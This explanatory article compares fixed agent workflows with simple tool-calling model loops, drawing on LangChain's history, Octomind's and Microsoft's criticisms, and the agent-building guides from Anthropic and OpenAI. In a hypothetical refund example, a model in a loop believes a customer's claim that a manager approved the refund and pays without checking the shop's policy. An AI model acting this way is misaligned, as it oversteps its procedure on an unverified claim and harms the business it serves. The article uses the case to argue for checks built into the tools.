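# Practitioner reports of replacing agent workflow code with simple model loops

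## Chains, graphs and loops: what was replaced and by what

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as fixing a bug or settling a customer's complaint. Many of the teams that began building agents in 2023 and 2024 chose the steps and their order in advance and wrote them into workflow code, often using a framework, a third-party library of ready-made parts for agents. Engineers at many companies have since reported deleting most of that code, giving the model some tools, and letting it choose its own next step in a short loop. They say the resulting agent worked better or was at least easier to change.

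Most of these accounts come from people who build or sell agents, and they use words like "framework" and "abstraction" loosely. Two teams that both say they returned to a simple loop may have done quite different things. Recognizing the difference requires some understanding of how the underlying code works.

### How a language model comes to act

By itself, a language model turns text into more text. It is stateless, meaning that it retains nothing from one call to the next (Grootendorst, 2026, *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*). To maintain a conversation, the surrounding program keeps a list of messages and sends the whole list with every call. The list starts with standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by the user's message, and the program adds everything that follows.

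Text alone cannot look up an order in a database. So along with the messages the program sends a definition of each available tool: its name, a description of its purpose and the arguments it takes. The model can then reply with a tool call, a structured request to run one of those tools. In the format that the AI company Anthropic uses for its Claude models, which Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, a call has an identifier, a tool name and an input, roughly like this:

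`{"id": "call_1", "name": "get_order", "input": {"order_id": "5512"}}`

All execution happens in the program, which reads the request, queries the database and adds the result to the message list under the same identifier. The model receives the result on the next call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a contract: the developer specifies what operations exist, and the model chooses when and how to call them. The model receives a tool's definition and results, but not the code behind it.

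All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider in one call. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's newer models take up to a million tokens and its others 200,000, and everything counts toward the limit, including tool definitions, tool results and the reply. Accuracy also falls as the window fills, so a large window does not remove the problem.

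Tool output takes up most of an agent's context window. *The canonical agent architecture* (Goyal, 2025) reports that tool results make up 67.6% of the tokens in a typical agent conversation, tool definitions 10.7% and the system prompt 3.4%. These figures are rough at best, because the article was published on the blog of Braintrust, which sells software for testing agents, and does not describe the conversations it calls "typical".

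A long run therefore needs a way to shorten its history. Compaction replaces earlier parts with a summary so that the run can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two ways to trigger this. The developer's program can request a summary, or Anthropic's service can write one automatically once the input reaches a set size, which must be at least 50,000 tokens. A recipe in Anthropic's Claude Cookbook leaves the decision to the program, which can compact a help-desk agent's history after every few support tickets, a natural break in the work. A summary can omit something that a later step needs, so some developers write their own summarization prompt.

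Engineers call all the software around the model the harness. It includes the loop, the tools, the context handling and the permissions.

### Chains and graphs

A chain is the simplest kind of workflow code, in which each model call processes the output of the previous one. LangChain, the company behind one of the most popular agent frameworks, says chains suit well-defined tasks that break into small, checkable steps, such as translating a document and then checking the translation for consistency. Another common chain answers questions from a company's files. Code runs a search, and the model writes an answer from the results. LangChain's *LangGraph* (2024) explains that if the first search finds nothing useful, the model cannot try a better query, because the chain only runs forward.

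Graphs are more flexible than chains. In LangChain's documentation, a graph consists of a shared state (a record of what the program knows so far), nodes, which are functions that read and update the state, and edges, which determine which node runs next. A fixed edge always leads to the same node, while a conditional edge runs a function, often one that calls a model, to choose the next node. A model can therefore affect the path through the graph, but only where the developer has added a conditional edge and only by choosing from the nodes the developer has listed for it.

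LangChain's older chains had no cycles. LangGraph, the library LangChain introduced in that 2024 post, allowed an edge to lead back to an earlier node, so a graph can also be a complete model loop. Such a graph needs one node for the model, one for the tools, a fixed edge from the tools back to the model, and a conditional edge that leads out when the model stops calling tools. A diagram of nodes and edges therefore doesn't show whether the model or the code decides the next step. When practitioners contrast graphs with loops, they mean graphs whose nodes spell out the business procedure.

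### The loop

A model loop has no procedure in it. The program calls the model, runs the tools it asks for, returns the results and repeats until it reaches a stopping condition. With the usual exits it looks like this:

```
messages = [instructions, user_request]
for turn in 1..MAX_TURNS:
    reply = call_model(messages, tools)
    append reply to messages
    if reply has no tool calls:
        return reply.text                # exit: no tool call
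    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "done":
            return call.input.message    # exit: explicit "done"
        append run_tool(call) to messages
raise TurnLimitReached                   # exit: turn limit
```

Goyal gives a version of about the same length and says that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI's developer toolkit Agents SDK use this architecture.

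By default, the loop stops when the model makes no tool call, which OpenAI's *Running agents* describes as the point where the model has produced a final answer. But a reply without a tool call can also mean that the model refused or hit a length limit halfway through, and Anthropic leaves those cases for the developer to handle. Agents also quit early. Zunic, in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks*, reports this from Browser Use, a company whose agents operate web browsers, and blames it partly on missing context. Zunic's remedy is a tool that the model calls only to announce that the task is complete. When a Browser Use agent works unattended, only a call to that tool ends the run. Quick interactive sessions still end when the model makes no tool call.

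The turn limit catches the opposite fault, an agent that never finishes. *How to Write an Agent*, a March 2025 introduction to a toolkit named Nerve, gives an example that caps cost and running time as well as steps. OpenAI classes a run that hits its turn limit as a failure, alongside tool errors, but treats a pause for human approval as an expected interruption from which the run later resumes.

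Most of this goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had a model answer questions by alternating between a written thought, an action and an observation of what the action returned. Formally, an agent at each step picks an action from a set A, given everything it has seen and done so far. *ReAct* widened the set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An action from L is a thought, which changes nothing in the outside world and only adds text to the context, where it can guide the next choice. For the question-answering tasks, the actions in A were searching Wikipedia, looking up a string on a page, and `finish`, which ended the run with an answer, as today's "done" tool does.

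The early results were modest. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct got 27.4% right. The same model got 25.7% when it acted without thoughts and 29.4% when it reasoned without tools. On Fever, a fact-checking test, ReAct scored highest of the three, at 60.9%. Yao and colleagues capped runs at seven steps on HotpotQA and five on Fever because they found that more steps did not help. They also found a fault specific to the loop, in which the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. They counted this as a reasoning error. Reasoning errors made up 47% of the ReAct failures they labelled by hand, compared with 16% for reasoning without tools.

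ReAct's larger gains came on interactive tasks such as ALFWorld, a text-based household game, but the reason for them is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the performance to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, not to the mixing of thoughts with actions. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting method, but it applies less to current agents, whose makers train them to use tools. Anthropic reports that it has optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools for tasks such as running shell commands and editing files. Zunic likewise attributes the success of bare loops to models trained with reinforcement learning on coding and browsing. The loop has hardly changed since 2022, so if it works much better now, changes in the models are the first explanation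 to consider.

An engineer who says that an agent is "just a for-loop" has probably left operational code out of the line count. Even Zunic, who thinks that the less you build the more it works, lists retries, rate limits, connection recovery, compaction and token tracking as necessary, though he classes them as operations. Grootendorst's TinyAgent, a teaching example, has about 600 lines without any production features.

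### One refund, handled twice

Suppose a shop refunds any order that is more than seven days late. On 12 March a customer writes that order 5512 was due on 3 March and hasn't arrived, and asks for a refund.

The shop's first system is a graph with four nodes. The first node calls a model to classify the message as a refund request rather than, say, a question about prices. (LangChain's documentation has nearly the same example.) The second is code that finds the order number and fetches the record. The third, also code, compares the dates with the policy and pays the refund because nine days is more than seven. The fourth calls a model again to write a polite reply. The only decision left to the model is how to classify the message.

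The second system is a loop with three tools: `get_order`, `get_policy` and `issue_refund`. The message list starts with the shop's instructions and the complaint.

| Model call | What the model returns | What the program adds | Messages in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to `get_order` for 5512 | The record: £64, due 3 March, not delivered | 4 |
| 2 | A call to `get_policy` on late delivery | The rule: full refund after seven days | 6 |
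| 3 | A call to `issue_refund` for £64 | Confirmation of the payment | 8 |
| 4 | A reply to the customer, with no tool call | Nothing, and the loop ends | 9 |

The customer gets the same £64, but the loop takes four model calls instead of the graph's two. Each call in the loop resends the message list, so the model processes 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20 messages in total. The graph is the better choice for a routine complaint.

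In a stranger case, a customer orders a kettle as 5512, gets tired of waiting and buys the same kettle again as 5547. Order 5512 then arrives nine days late, and the customer asks the shop to refund the kettle they don't need. The graph labels the message a refund request, takes the first order number in it, finds that the delivery was nine days late and refunds 5512, the kettle the customer is keeping. The second kettle still ships, even though every node worked as designed. A competent model in a loop can look up both orders, find that 5547 has not left the warehouse, fetch the rule on cancellations and refund that order. The developers could add a branch for duplicate orders to the graph, but somebody has to notice the case first.

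The loop can fail too, since its order of steps depends on instructions that the model may not follow. For example, a customer whose order is two days late writes that a manager has already approved a refund. Because of that claim, the model calls `issue_refund` straight after `get_order`, without checking the policy. A bug in the graph's code could make the policy check wrong, but the graph cannot skip the check, because every path to the payment goes through it.

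The obvious fix is to put the check inside the tool, so that `issue_refund` compares the dates itself and rejects the request. The shop then has a loop with some fixed procedure in it. LangChain had mixtures like this in mind in 2024. It had seen that companies putting agents into production often wanted more control than a bare loop gave them, for example to force a particular tool call at the start, and it offered LangGraph to provide that control. Some of the workflow code that teams later deleted had therefore been written to control an earlier generation of loops, so the history is not a simple move from graphs to loops.

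### Three changes under one name

Imagine that the shop's engineers now publish a post saying they have ripped out their framework. It could describe any of three changes.

Removing the library is the mildest change. The engineers rewrite the four nodes as ordinary functions that run in the same order. This removes LangGraph but gives the model no more freedom. Any gain comes from code that is easier to read and debug.

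Control transfer removes the procedure itself and lets the model choose the next step. In the table, the shop moves from the graph to the loop. It could make this change without removing any library, since LangGraph can express the loop in two nodes.

Tool reduction starts from an agent that already runs in a loop. A team might replace a dozen narrow lookup tools with one that runs read-only database queries, or delete code that trimmed the message history. The model still chooses the steps, but from a different set of actions.

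Readers can classify a report by comparing what chose the next step in the old system with what chooses it in the new one. If code chose in both, the team has removed a library at most. If the choice moved from code to the model, the change is a control transfer, and the usual sign is the removal of named stages such as "classify" or "plan". If the model chose in both, the difference is likely to be in the tool list and the context handling. Many reports describe more than one of these changes. Some don't explain how the old system chose its steps, so even those with emphatic titles can't support a claim about control transfer.

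Vercel, a web-hosting company, removed 80% of the tools from its internal data agent and let the model query the data warehouse directly, which is clearly tool reduction. Zunic's post is harder to classify. It attacks agent frameworks, and Browser Use did discard its whole agent and start again, but the most concrete change it describes is replacing a small set of click, type and scroll operations with raw browser commands, which is also tool reduction. It is unclear whether control also moved to the model, since Zunic never explains how the old agent got from one step to the next. A few months later, Zunic's *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses* rejected the remaining helper functions, a plain case of tool reduction.

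Keeping the three separate helps because evidence for one barely supports the others. Goyal strongly favors the bare loop but gives the opposite advice on tools, which is to break a general interface into narrow functions with few arguments. Those functions scored better in Goyal's own test. The evidence for all three is also confounded by model improvements. Teams tend to rebuild when better models come out, so an agent may do better after a rewrite because of the new model. Zunic concedes in passing that models had improved a great deal since the first version of Browser Use.

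### Timeline

- October 2022: Yao and colleagues publish ReAct, in the same month as the first release of LangChain.
- Spring 2023: AutoGPT, an open-source agent that runs in a loop, becomes famous.
- January 2024: LangChain introduces LangGraph, which adds cycles to its chains.
- August 2025: Goyal calls a while loop with tools the canonical agent architecture.
- October 2025: OpenAI launches a set of agent-building tools with OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025).
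- January 2026: Browser Use publishes Zunic's post against agent frameworks.
- April 2026: Browser Use publishes the sequel, against helper functions.
- June 2026: OpenAI announces the end of Agent Builder, its workflow product, with 30 November as the shutdown date in OpenAI's *Deprecations*.
- August 2026: the Chinese AI company DeepSeek releases a preview of an open-source harness, the subject of InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness Opens the Door* (2026).
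- September 2026: Zaninotto (2026), in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, audits 246 open-source repositories related to coding-agent harnesses.
- October 2026: InfoQ's *The Evolution of Agentic Harnesses* recommends the least complex design that meets a team's needs for reliability, speed and cost.
- November 2026: Grootendorst compares four open-source harnesses that turn the same model into four different agents.

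## Octomind removes LangChain, and how LangChain changed

Octomind makes AI agents that write and repair end-to-end tests, which are scripts that click through a web application as a user would. It used LangChain in production for more than 12 months, starting in early 2023, and removed it in 2024. Fabian Both, an engineer at the company, explained the decision that June in a post titled *why we no longer use LangChain for building our AI agents*. The post is almost entirely about the library, with little about how to design agents.

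LangChain suited Octomind while the company's needs were simple. As those needs grew, the engineers had to dig through the library's internals to change low-level behavior, and often they couldn't change it because LangChain hides so much by design. Eventually they spent as much time understanding and debugging LangChain as building features.

Octomind's example of the problem is a program that translates "hello!" into Italian. With OpenAI's own package, the program creates a client, sends it a short list of messages and reads the reply. Octomind counts one class and one function call in this version, and three classes and four function calls in the LangChain version. The developer also has to learn three new concepts to use LangChain. A prompt template is a message with blanks to fill in. An output parser extracts the text from the reply. A chain joins the pieces with Python's `|` symbol,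 which LangChain gives a new meaning.

Octomind admits that this example is trivial, which makes it about the least favorable test for a library. The extra layer is more likely to help when a program has to switch between models from different companies. Octomind accepts abstraction in general and praises Python's `requests` package, which fetches data from a web address in two lines where the built-in tools need about six. It objects that LangChain hid a lot while saving nothing in cases like this one.

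### What Octomind could not build

The post's two more serious complaints are about designs that LangChain did not support. Octomind wanted to replace its single sequential agent with a more complex design, such as an agent that starts sub-agents and exchanges information with them. It also wanted to change which tools an agent could use during a run, depending on business rules and the model's output. LangChain offered no way to observe an agent's state from outside, so Octomind scaled back its plans to fit the library.

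Neither feature is exotic in a loop that a team has written itself. The program can simply send a different tool list with each model call. The shop with the refund agent, for instance, could withhold the payment tool until the agent had read the policy:

```
allowed = [get_order, get_policy]
if policy_was_read(messages):
    allowed.append(issue_refund)
reply = call_model(messages, allowed)
```

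The code for a basic sub-agent is also short. The sub-agent is a tool whose function runs a second loop with its own message list and returns the final text. Letting the two agents talk back and forth takes more work. LangChain's design stopped Octomind because it kept the loop inside a class that Octomind could not easily change.

So Octomind removed a library, but it never reports that the model now makes decisions that code used to make. Its general advice leans the other way, since it expects most teams to write mainly sequential code, and even those with agents to rarely need more than a "predetermined sequential flow" with some business logic around it.

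There may not have been much control left to transfer. LangChain's core agent class at the time, `AgentExecutor`, was already a model loop, as LangChain explained when it introduced LangGraph. Octomind complains about the limits of "LangChain Agents" without naming the class it used, but if it means `AgentExecutor`, the code it removed already ran a model loop.

Octomind reports simpler code, a happier team and faster development after removing LangChain, but gives no figures to support this. It also gives no figures, before or after the change, for how often its agents produced a working test or what a test cost. The engineers had used LangChain in production for a year, so their account of working with it is credible, but the post offers no evidence on whether their agents improved.

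### Others who left or backed away

People had been complaining about LangChain for about a year by then. In July 2023 an engineer at BuzzFeed described trying to build a chatbot with it. According to Best of AI's summary, *The Problem With LangChain* (2023), the introductory guide was hard to follow, and the agent's process for selecting tools was fragile and failed at random. After a month the engineer went back to a lower-level ReAct loop and immediately found the conversations better and more accurate. Unlike Octomind, the engineer claims an improvement in quality, but the claim rests on one person's judgment of one chatbot.

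Microsoft's ISE group, which builds production systems with some of the company's largest customers, published its reservations about LangChain in September 2024. Michael Lanzetta, who co-wrote Microsoft's *Earning Agentic (and LangChain) Complexity* (2024), had strongly advocated the library in early 2023. The group now wrote that it could no longer give LangChain "an unqualified endorsement". Like Octomind, it had found the abstractions hard to adapt, for example when it wanted to change an agent's default prompts or how the model received tool descriptions. It had also seen LangChain updates break customers' projects and force significant rework. Most of Microsoft's own product teams avoided the library because of reported security issues.

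The other credited author, Juan Burckhardt, counted the outside packages that LangChain brings into a typical chatbot that answers questions from a company's data. He counted 90 dependencies for the main package and 155 for the package of community integrations. These figures overstate the number of distinct packages, because his command counted the lines of a printed tree in which a shared package can appear many times. A scan of the same setup found no known vulnerabilities. Still, somebody has to keep each dependency up to date, and a team that calls a model provider directly needs far fewer of them.

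In 2024, the Microsoft group was dissatisfied with LangChain but wanted more workflow code, which is evidence against a general move to simple model loops. The group had found agents brittle and hard to debug, with wide swings in accuracy and response time, and recent customers had explicitly avoided them. It preferred a fixed set of components in a predictable order, such as routing, query rewriting and generation, because engineers could then measure and improve each one separately.

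Leaving a framework also has drawbacks. In June 2025, Browser Use replaced LangChain's model connections with its own. The first release without LangChain did not support Amazon's Bedrock service, DeepSeek or Ollama (a program for running models locally), so users who needed them had to stay on the previous version. The company's agent now runs on Pydantic AI, another third-party agent library, according to the package page for *browser-use 1.0.8* (Zunic, 2026). That release came out ten months after Zunic's post against agent frameworks.

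### What LangChain conceded

Harrison Chase, who started LangChain as a side project in late 2022 and now runs the company, has accepted much of this criticism. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) dates the complaints to the summer of 2023. Some faults were fixable, including breaking changes, hidden prompts, a bloated package and outdated documentation. The harder problem was that the interfaces that made LangChain quick to start with gave developers too little control when they tried to customize them for production.

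In *How to think about agent frameworks*, published in April 2025, Chase had already explained why the problem Octomind complained about does so much damage. He wrote that an agent fails either because the model is too weak or because it received the wrong context, and that in his experience the cause is very often the context. A class that assembles the context out of sight therefore hides what the developer most needs to inspect.

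Chase did not accept that frameworks were pointless. In *On Agent Frameworks and Agent Observability*, Chase (2026) recalls that this criticism was hard to reconcile with how many teams were using them. Usage is weak evidence that frameworks are useful, though, and a company LangChain names as a customer may not use its frameworks. In October 2025 Chase listed Vanta and Harvey among the companies whose agents run on LangChain's technologies, but four months later named both as customers that use none of its open-source frameworks. They pay for LangSmith, its separate product for monitoring and testing agents, which works with any framework or none.

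### What LangGraph adds to a loop

LangChain began work on LangGraph in the summer of 2023 and released it in January 2024, five months before Octomind's post, which doesn't mention it. LangGraph is meant both to give developers control over the steps and to keep long runs going.

An agent written as one `while` loop is a single running function. If the server restarts nine minutes into a ten-minute job, the work is lost. If the agent needs a manager's approval, the process has to sit and wait, perhaps for days. Campos (2025), in *Building LangGraph*, describes how the library avoids this by dividing a run into discrete steps:

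1. LangGraph keeps the agent's data in named channels, each with a version number. It runs every node that subscribes to a channel whose version has changed.
2. If several nodes are due, they run in parallel, each on its own copy of the data.
3. When all of them have finished, LangGraph merges their changes in a fixed order, so the result doesn't depend on which node was fastest.
4. It saves a checkpoint containing the data, the version numbers and a record of which versions each node has seen.

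Any machine can load the checkpoint and continue. In the refund shop, the agent could ask to pay £64, the program could save its state and shut down, and two days later a different server could make the payment after a manager approved it.

Campos argues that developers who write an agent as one big loop lose the ability to add checkpoints and human approval. This is overstated for a simple agent, because the message list holds most of what the run needs and a few lines of code can save it to a database after every turn. Checkpointing gets harder when several tools run at once or a sub-agent is halfway through its work. It's hardest when a server crashes after making a payment but before recording it, since the resumed agent may pay again. Checkpoints between steps don't prevent this by themselves, so the payment tool needs its own protection against duplicates.

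Campos concedes that some agents need no framework. The post lists six features that LangGraph's designers considered important in production: parallel steps, streaming of partial output, a task queue, checkpoints, human approval and tracing. A short agent that needs few of them might as well do without a framework. Octomind would probably say that more agents can do without one, since it counts saving an application's state among the ordinary programming tasks that need no AI framework.

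### The loop becomes the default again

LangGraph gave developers control but was harder to learn, so LangChain rebuilt its original library and released version 1.0 in October 2025. Runkle (2025), in *LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones*, admits that the old abstractions were sometimes too heavy and that the package had grown unwieldy. LangChain moved the old chains to a separate package for legacy code. The new version centers on `create_agent`, a function that takes a model, tools and a system prompt, and runs a model loop.

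In April 2025 Chase wrote about an early LangChain agent class that took a model, a prompt and tools: "It didn't provide enough control back then, and it doesn't now." Chase doubted that such abstractions were good enough for reliable agents, and thought they might never be. But by October the company's recommended starting point took the same three inputs.

Developers can modify LangChain's new loop by attaching middleware, their own functions that execute before or after the whole run, before or after each model call, or around each model or tool call. LangChain also supplies ready-made middleware, including some that pauses for human approval, summarizes a long history or removes personal data. In an example from LangChain's current documentation, middleware gives expert users an advanced search tool and a data-analysis tool, while beginners get a simple search and a calculator. Because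 this code runs around every model call, a developer could also choose the tools according to what has happened so far in the run, a feature Octomind wanted but couldn't build.

Deep Agents, a larger harness that LangChain builds on the same loop, provides the other feature, sub-agents. It also adds planning and file storage, and leaves more decisions to the model. LangChain describes this approach in its reference pages as "trust the LLM", meaning that the agent can do anything its tools allow, so developers have to set limits in the tools or in the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent runs.

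LangChain still recommends graphs for some work. Runkle suggests LangGraph for processes that mix fixed and model-chosen steps, sensitive tasks that need more oversight, and cases where a team has to control cost or response time closely. In a 2026 talk, Sequoia Capital's *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness*, Chase said that many developers built fixed architectures in 2023 and 2024 because models were not good enough to run in a loop. He added that many customers in financial services still want fixed architectures because they find Deep Agents "way too scary" and prefer something more predictable. Chase has products to sell for both approaches, but as a founder he has little reason to invent customers who are afraid of the newest one.

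### Whether the critics were right

The order of LangChain's designs complicates the view that, with version 1.0, the best-known agent framework gave in to its critics and finally adopted the simple loop they had recommended.

| Design | Available | What chooses the next step | How far developers can change the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| `AgentExecutor` | By 2023 | The model | Very little |
| LangGraph | January 2024 | Code, the model or a mixture | They build it themselves |
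| `create_agent` | October 2025 | The model | At set points, through middleware |
| Deep Agents | By October 2025 | The model | At set points, with more parts supplied |

The critics were largely right about the library. When LangChain announced version 0.1 of LangGraph, it wrote that `AgentExecutor` "hides too many details from the developer", and its later changes closely follow the complaints. Microsoft objected to breaking changes, and with version 1.0 LangChain promised none before 2.0.

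LangChain's history gives the critics much less support on control transfer. The company started with a loop, moved toward graphs because teams in production needed more control, and then returned to a loop that developers could modify. Chase gives better models as one reason for the return. But models and middleware improved over the same period, and LangChain's announcements include no test that separates their effects, so this history doesn't show how much each contributed. In April 2025 Chase objected that an OpenAI guide conflated the choice of library with the choice of control. Latent Space's *In the Matter of OpenAI vs LangGraph* described the same dispute as a contest between letting a big model take control and writing code, which leaves no obvious place for a framework whose standard agent is a loop.

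Critics can still reasonably ask why a team should import a library if the default agent is a loop of a dozen lines. A library helps teams that need saved state, approvals or easy switching between model providers, but they have to update their code when the library changes. LangChain steered developers away from `AgentExecutor` and toward LangGraph, whose ready-made loop was called `create_react_agent`. It then deprecated that function in favor of `create_agent` after about a year of production use. The second move was small because the two functions are similar, but a team that had followed the company's advice since 2023 would have changed its agent's entry point twice.

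Octomind had advised keeping things simple until the patterns for building agents settled. By that reasoning, the case for a framework is stronger now than in 2024, because the tool-calling loop has become the standard design. But Chase counts three generations of agents in three years and thinks frameworks stay useful only if they evolve as fast as the models do. It's hard to see how a library can change that fast and also keep a promise not to break anyone's code.

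## What Anthropic and OpenAI advised, and OpenAI's withdrawn workflow builder

Anthropic published its best-known guide to building agents in December 2024, and OpenAI followed in 2025 with the guide that Chase objected to. In its guide, Anthropic advises using the simplest design that does the job, which in many of its examples is a fixed workflow. Advocates of simple loops nevertheless often cite the guide as if it showed that loops beat workflows.

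### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, draws on a year of work with "dozens of teams" in different industries. Anthropic reports that the most successful teams used simple patterns rather than complex frameworks or specialized libraries.

That evidence is thin because Anthropic doesn't name or count the teams, explain how it judged success, or say what share of the less successful teams used frameworks. Good engineers might avoid frameworks and also build good agents, in which case the frameworks may have done no harm. The claim is best read as an informed impression from people who had seen a lot of agents.

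Anthropic's advice on frameworks resembles Octomind's complaint of six months earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that frameworks make it easy to start, but warns that the extra layers can hide the prompts and responses developers need to see, and can make it tempting to add unnecessary complexity. It suggests calling the model directly first, because many patterns take only a few lines of code. It also says developers who do use a framework should understand the underlying code, since wrong assumptions about it are a common source of customer error. This advice supports removing the library, but doesn't address whether the model or the code should choose the next step.

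Anthropic's guide distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, praised the guide for defining "agent" clearly and sticking to the definition, which few people who use the word had done.

Anthropic expects the simplest option, a single model call with some retrieved documents and worked examples in the prompt, to be enough for many applications. Workflows suit well-defined tasks that need predictable results, and agents suit tasks that require flexibility. Both often cost more and respond more slowly than a single call, so Anthropic advises adding either one only when it demonstrably improves the outcome.

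### Five workflows before the first agent

The middle of the guide describes five workflow patterns. They differ in how much the code leaves to the model:

| Pattern | What the code fixes | What the model decides | One of Anthropic's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | The order of the calls, and any checks between them | The content of each step | Write an outline, check it, then write the document |
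| Routing | The available branches and what happens in each | Which branch a request takes | Send refund requests and technical questions to different processes |
| Parallelization | The subtasks, or the number of attempts at one task, and how to combine the results | The content of each result | Have several prompts review the same code for security flaws |
| Orchestrator-workers | That one call assigns work, others do it, and the first combines the results | What the subtasks are | Change several files when nobody knows in advance which ones |
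| Evaluator-optimizer | That a writing call and a reviewing call alternate | What to revise, and whether another round is needed | Refine a literary translation |

The refund shop's graph is routing followed by a few fixed steps. Anthropic suggests routing different kinds of requests separately because tuning a prompt for one kind can make it worse at others. The rationale for parallelization is similar. Having one model answer a customer while another screens the message for inappropriate content tends to work better than having one model do both in a single call.

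The last two patterns are close to being agents. In orchestrator-workers, the model determines what work needs doing, but the code still fixes one round of delegation and one of merging. Evaluator-optimizer runs in a loop, but it is still a workflow rather than a model loop because the code requires a review after every draft.

After all five patterns, Anthropic turns to agents, which it describes as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop" and often straightforward to implement. This passage is the most useful one for people who want to delete their workflow code, but Anthropic says agents are for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or hardcode a path, and where the developer has some trust in the model's decisions. It also warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. A model that gets each step right 98%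 of the time and never catches a mistake would complete 20 steps without an error only about 67% of the time. Real agents can do better because a tool result may reveal an error in time to fix it, and Anthropic calls this kind of feedback crucial.

It singles out customer support and coding as promising uses for agents. Coding agents can use automated tests to check whether their solutions work. Customer support users can confirm that they got what they needed, and some companies are confident enough in their agents to charge only for successful resolutions.

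Even a simple loop took work, mostly on the tools. When Anthropic built an agent for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, it spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. The model kept making mistakes with relative file paths after moving to another directory, so Anthropic changed the tool to require absolute paths, which stopped the mistakes.

### Two meanings of "simple"

The shop's model loop would need less code than its graph, but the graph is easier to predict because its steps never change. Anthropic orders its designs by how easy they are to predict, so the agent comes last even though its code is short. A reader who takes "keep it simple" to mean "write less code" can conclude from the same guide that the agent should come first.

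Early readers mostly understood this correctly. The Decoder headlined its article *Anthropic says most tasks don't require complex AI agents*. Spring (2025), the maker of a popular Java framework, published instructions for implementing the patterns with its Spring AI library. Using a library fits poorly with the advice to call the model directly, but it is consistent with the advice to use simple workflows.

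Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice. It charges for the text its models process, and developers who call its API directly have to do more work to switch to a competitor than those whose framework supports both. The guide also promotes the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools. But telling customers that they may not need an agent costs Anthropic money, which makes that part of the advice more credible. Anthropic's later e-book, *Building Effective AI Agents*, available to readers who fill in a form, does name customers, including Coinbase, Intercom and Thomson Reuters. It reports a productivity gain of 20 to 60 percent at a retail bank that used agents to write credit memos. That gain is measured against people reviewing the sources by hand, so it can't help anyone choose between a workflow and a loop.

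### OpenAI: one agent first

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* is more favorable to agents than Anthropic's guide. It likewise relies on "numerous customer deployments" that OpenAI doesn't name, but it defines "workflow" differently. Anthropic uses the word for the alternative to an agent, while OpenAI uses it for any series of steps that gets a user what they want, such as booking a table. OpenAI defines an agent as a system in which a model manages those steps, so its agents normally execute workflows, which would be a contradiction under Anthropic's definitions.

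OpenAI recommends agents for three kinds of work that ordinary automation handles badly: decisions that need judgment, tasks whose rules have become too complicated to maintain, and tasks that depend heavily on free text or conversation. Its example of a decision that needs judgment is whether to approve a refund. The shop can apply its seven-day rule without judgment, but it needs judgment to handle the customer with two kettles. For tasks that meet none of these criteria, OpenAI says a deterministic solution may be enough.

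The guide's central mechanism, called a run, is typically the model loop. The Agents SDK, a library OpenAI had released in March 2025, provides that loop in the function `Runner.run()`.

OpenAI then advises developers to get as much as possible out of one agent before adding others. A call center with many kinds of customer doesn't need an agent for each. It can use a single prompt with blanks for details such as the caller's name and usual complaints. OpenAI gives two signs that it may be time to split an agent:

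- The prompt has accumulated so many if-then branches that it has become hard to extend.
- The model keeps choosing the wrong tool, even after the developer has improved the names and descriptions. Overlap matters more than the count here. Some agents manage more than 15 distinct tools, while others struggle with fewer than 10 similar ones.

An agent can be split into several in two ways. In the manager pattern, one agent stays in charge and uses the others as sub-agents. In the decentralized pattern, an agent hands the conversation to another and takes no further part. The model makes the handoff by calling a tool, and the SDK then starts the new agent with the conversation so far. For example, a triage agent could hand a late-delivery complaint to an orders agent.

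In both patterns the model still chooses what happens next. Anthropic advises developers to start with a single model call, then add fixed steps and later autonomy, while OpenAI advises them to start with an autonomous loop and add more loops. This is the biggest difference between the two guides, and neither company offers a test of which approach works better.

OpenAI tells developers to turn existing operating procedures and support scripts into numbered instructions, with a clear action for every step and a branch for missing information. It also supplies a prompt that makes a model do the conversion. The shop's seven-day rule would move from code to text, where it is easier to change but the model can ignore it. OpenAI compensates with checks outside the prompt. It suggests rating each tool by risk and having a person approve high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, until the agent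 has proved reliable. Other checks run at the same time as the agent by default and stop it if they find a problem. This saves time, but if the agent makes a payment before a check finishes, the check can't reverse it.

### The case against graphs

In the guide, OpenAI briefly criticizes "declarative" frameworks, which make developers define every branch, loop and condition in advance as a graph. OpenAI concedes that graphs are visually clear, but argues that they become cumbersome as workflows grow more dynamic and that developers often have to learn a specialized language to write them. It says the Agents SDK instead lets developers write the logic in ordinary code.

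Chase said this argument confuses which library to use with whether the developer or the model controls the steps, since ordinary code can fix every step as firmly as a graph can. OpenAI makes a reasonable point about how pleasant each style is to write, but its argument doesn't show that the model should take control. It certainly doesn't show that developers should do without a library, because the alternative OpenAI offers is its own library.

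OpenAI clearly has a commercial interest in its guide. The code samples use OpenAI's SDK, which leads to sales of model use that OpenAI bills by the token. The guide closes by inviting companies to get in touch for help with their agents. OpenAI does say that developers can implement the same ideas with another library or from scratch.

### A canvas for workflows

On 6 October 2025, some months after criticizing graphs, OpenAI launched Agent Builder in beta. It was a visual canvas on which users built graphs by dragging nodes into place and connecting them. It was part of AgentKit, a set of tools that also included ChatKit, a chat window that developers can embed in their own products.

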